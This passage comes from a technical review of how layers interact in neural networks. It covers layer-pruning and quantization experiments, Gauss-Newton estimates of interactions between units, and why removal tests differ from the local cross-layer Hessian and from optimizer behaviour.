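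A better test would start before any induction heads have formed, use equal batch sizes and record the induction score after every update. The updates would have to be small, since a large one can skip the whole transition. To test composition itself, one version of the test would need to include the cross-layer part of the model-curvature term and an optimizer that can use negative curvature.

### Interactions in compressed models

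Compression gives more direct evidence that layers interact. Researchers can compute the four-loss difference for a trained model by damaging or removing two parts instead of changing them slightly.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four language models into groups of two adjacent layers. They measured the loss after removing every possible set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. Their interaction share is the average difference between the damage from removing groups together and the sum of the damages from removing them separately, divided by the average joint damage.

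| Model | Interaction share, 2 groups removed | Interaction share, most groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (6 groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (6 groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (6 groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (4 groups) |

The share rises partly because larger sets contain more pairs. When three groups are removed, interactions between pairs explain 52% to 76% of the departure from a simple sum. The rest comes from interactions among all three groups, and such higher-order effects grow as more groups are removed.

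In each model, three to five groups are critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubles perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). Among the other groups, removing two that are close together usually does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This extra damage falls roughly exponentially with their distance in depth, shrinking by a factor of 2.7 every 2.9 layers in Gemma and every 6.4 layers in Llama. Beyond about 10 layers, it is close to zero.

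These interactions change which layers are best to remove. The best set of four or more groups to remove always consisted of two or three separate runs. Removing the best single run of adjacent layers instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, studied smaller parts: attention heads and groups of feed-forward units. They removed each unit from a trained model on its own and recorded the change in the logits, $\delta z_u$. They then estimated the interaction between units $u$ and $v$ as

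$$H_{uv} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta z_u^\top F\, \delta z_v\right],$$

where $F$ is the curvature of cross-entropy in the logits, computed from the original model's predictions. This is the Gauss-Newton interaction with large changes instead of derivatives. It requires only one removal per unit, or 768 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while testing every pair would require 294,528.

In five language models, the average normalised interaction between an attention unit and a feed-forward unit was 0.74 to 0.98 times the average between units of the same type. Both averages can include pairs in different layers, so the ratio doesn't compare cross-layer with within-layer curvature.

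Using the interactions improved the choice of units to remove, lowering perplexity by 0.4 when removing 20% of the parameters and by 8.2 when removing 30%, with the split between attention and feed-forward units unchanged. Gong and colleagues also identified units that seemed unimportant by themselves but had strong interactions. In five models, they compared removing these units with removing weakly interacting units of similar individual importance. Removing the strongly interacting units did more damage in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to 23.7 percentage points.

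Measuring pairs of layers in this way goes back at least to 2023, when two teams used it for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (Schaefer, Lambert-Shirzad and colleagues, 2023) added a score from quantizing pairs of layers to the usual score from each layer's own Hessian. The combined score gave a better trade-off between accuracy and speed in two image models and the language model BERT. But the pair score subtracts only the larger of the two separate losses from the joint loss, so it is positive even when the two effects just add up and doesn't isolate interactions.

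The method by Deng, Sharify and colleagues isolates the cross-layer terms. In one image classifier, they chose two of four layers to store with 2 bits. The layers' separate effects favoured a pair with a predicted loss increase of 0.255, but including the interaction between the two layers raised it to 0.273. The separate effects for another pair added up to 0.394, but the errors partly cancelled, so the increase was only 0.254.

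### Why removing a layer doesn't measure the Hessian

These experiments show that layers interact, but their results can differ greatly from the local cross-layer curvature. In the trained two-weight model, where both weights are 1, the cross-layer entry is +1. Setting either weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, and so does setting both to zero. The measured interaction is therefore $0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which is opposite in sign to the Hessian's prediction of +1.

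The same reversal should happen in an induction circuit. Removing either the previous-token head or the induction head breaks the circuit. Once one is gone, removing the other does little further damage, so the interaction measured by removal is negative. Gong and colleagues' method would give a positive interaction, because removing either head changes the logits in the same way. The method adds the two changes together, so it can't detect that the second removal does little once the first head is gone.

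The positive interactions between nearby layers in the study by Su and colleagues therefore seem better explained by layers that can partly replace each other than by a circuit in which each part depends on the other. In two of the four models, pairs of groups that computed similar functions had larger interactions even after accounting for distance, but the evidence was weak in the third and absent in the fourth. Circuits may still contribute, because the average over many pairs can hide a few negative interactions.

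Su and colleagues also found direct evidence that removing groups is far too large a change for a local approximation. When they removed two groups together, the change in the logits differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%. The first-order approximation behind the Gauss-Newton matrix would make this difference zero. The difference must come from the model's second and higher derivatives, so it includes the kind of effect the model-curvature term describes. But the experiment can't separate the contribution of the second derivatives from that of the higher ones.

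Repeating the removal tests at every checkpoint wouldn't solve this problem. When both weights in the two-weight model are zero, removing them changes nothing, so the measured interaction is zero even though the cross-layer Hessian entry is −1. The tests miss this interaction because they show how existing parts of a model work together, while the early Hessian describes what would happen if parts that do nothing yet developed together.

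Studying a trained model also gives little information about how it developed during training, since cross-layer entries can change as much during a transition as they do in the small models. Strong interactions in the trained model could have developed gradually, suddenly or through later changes unrelated to the original circuit.

### Why optimizers and compression methods give different results

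An optimizer can correct errors over many steps. If the combined update to two layers overshoots, the line search can shorten the step, and the next gradient is computed at the new weights of both. Most compression methods make one large change, so any error from interactions they did not predict remains in the final model.

The pruning study supports this explanation. Su and colleagues repaired the pruned model by fitting one linear map for each run of removed layers. At the heaviest pruning levels, the repair reduced the interaction share by about a fifth to a half. The map acts on each token position separately, so unlike the heads in an induction circuit, it can't itself move information between tokens. The interactions it removed probably had more to do with how neighbouring layers transform the same vector than with moving information between tokens.

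The two kinds of experiment also use curvature for different purposes. An optimizer needs an update that lowers the loss, and a layerwise update can do that without matching the full one. A compression method has to predict the loss after a specific change, so an interaction that barely affects training speed can still change which layers the method should remove. Influence functions are closer to compression because they apply an approximate inverse Hessian once, with no later gradient to correct it. Hong and colleagues found that dropping cross-layer blocks could make influence functions less accurate.

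Small individual entries don't resolve the conflict either, because there can be many more entries between layers than within them. *CommuteProp* (2026), a method for fine-tuning a language model split into parts, relies on weak coupling between those parts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median Hessian entry between parts was 7% as large as the median entry within a part. In a model with 28 equal layers, cross-layer entries 7% as large as within-layer entries would add up to 1.9 times the within-layer total if they all had the same sign, but would largely cancel if their signs were mixed. The effect of cross-layer entries therefore depends on the direction in which the weights change, which is why Granziol and Juarev could find strong coupling in a trained model even though layerwise training works well.
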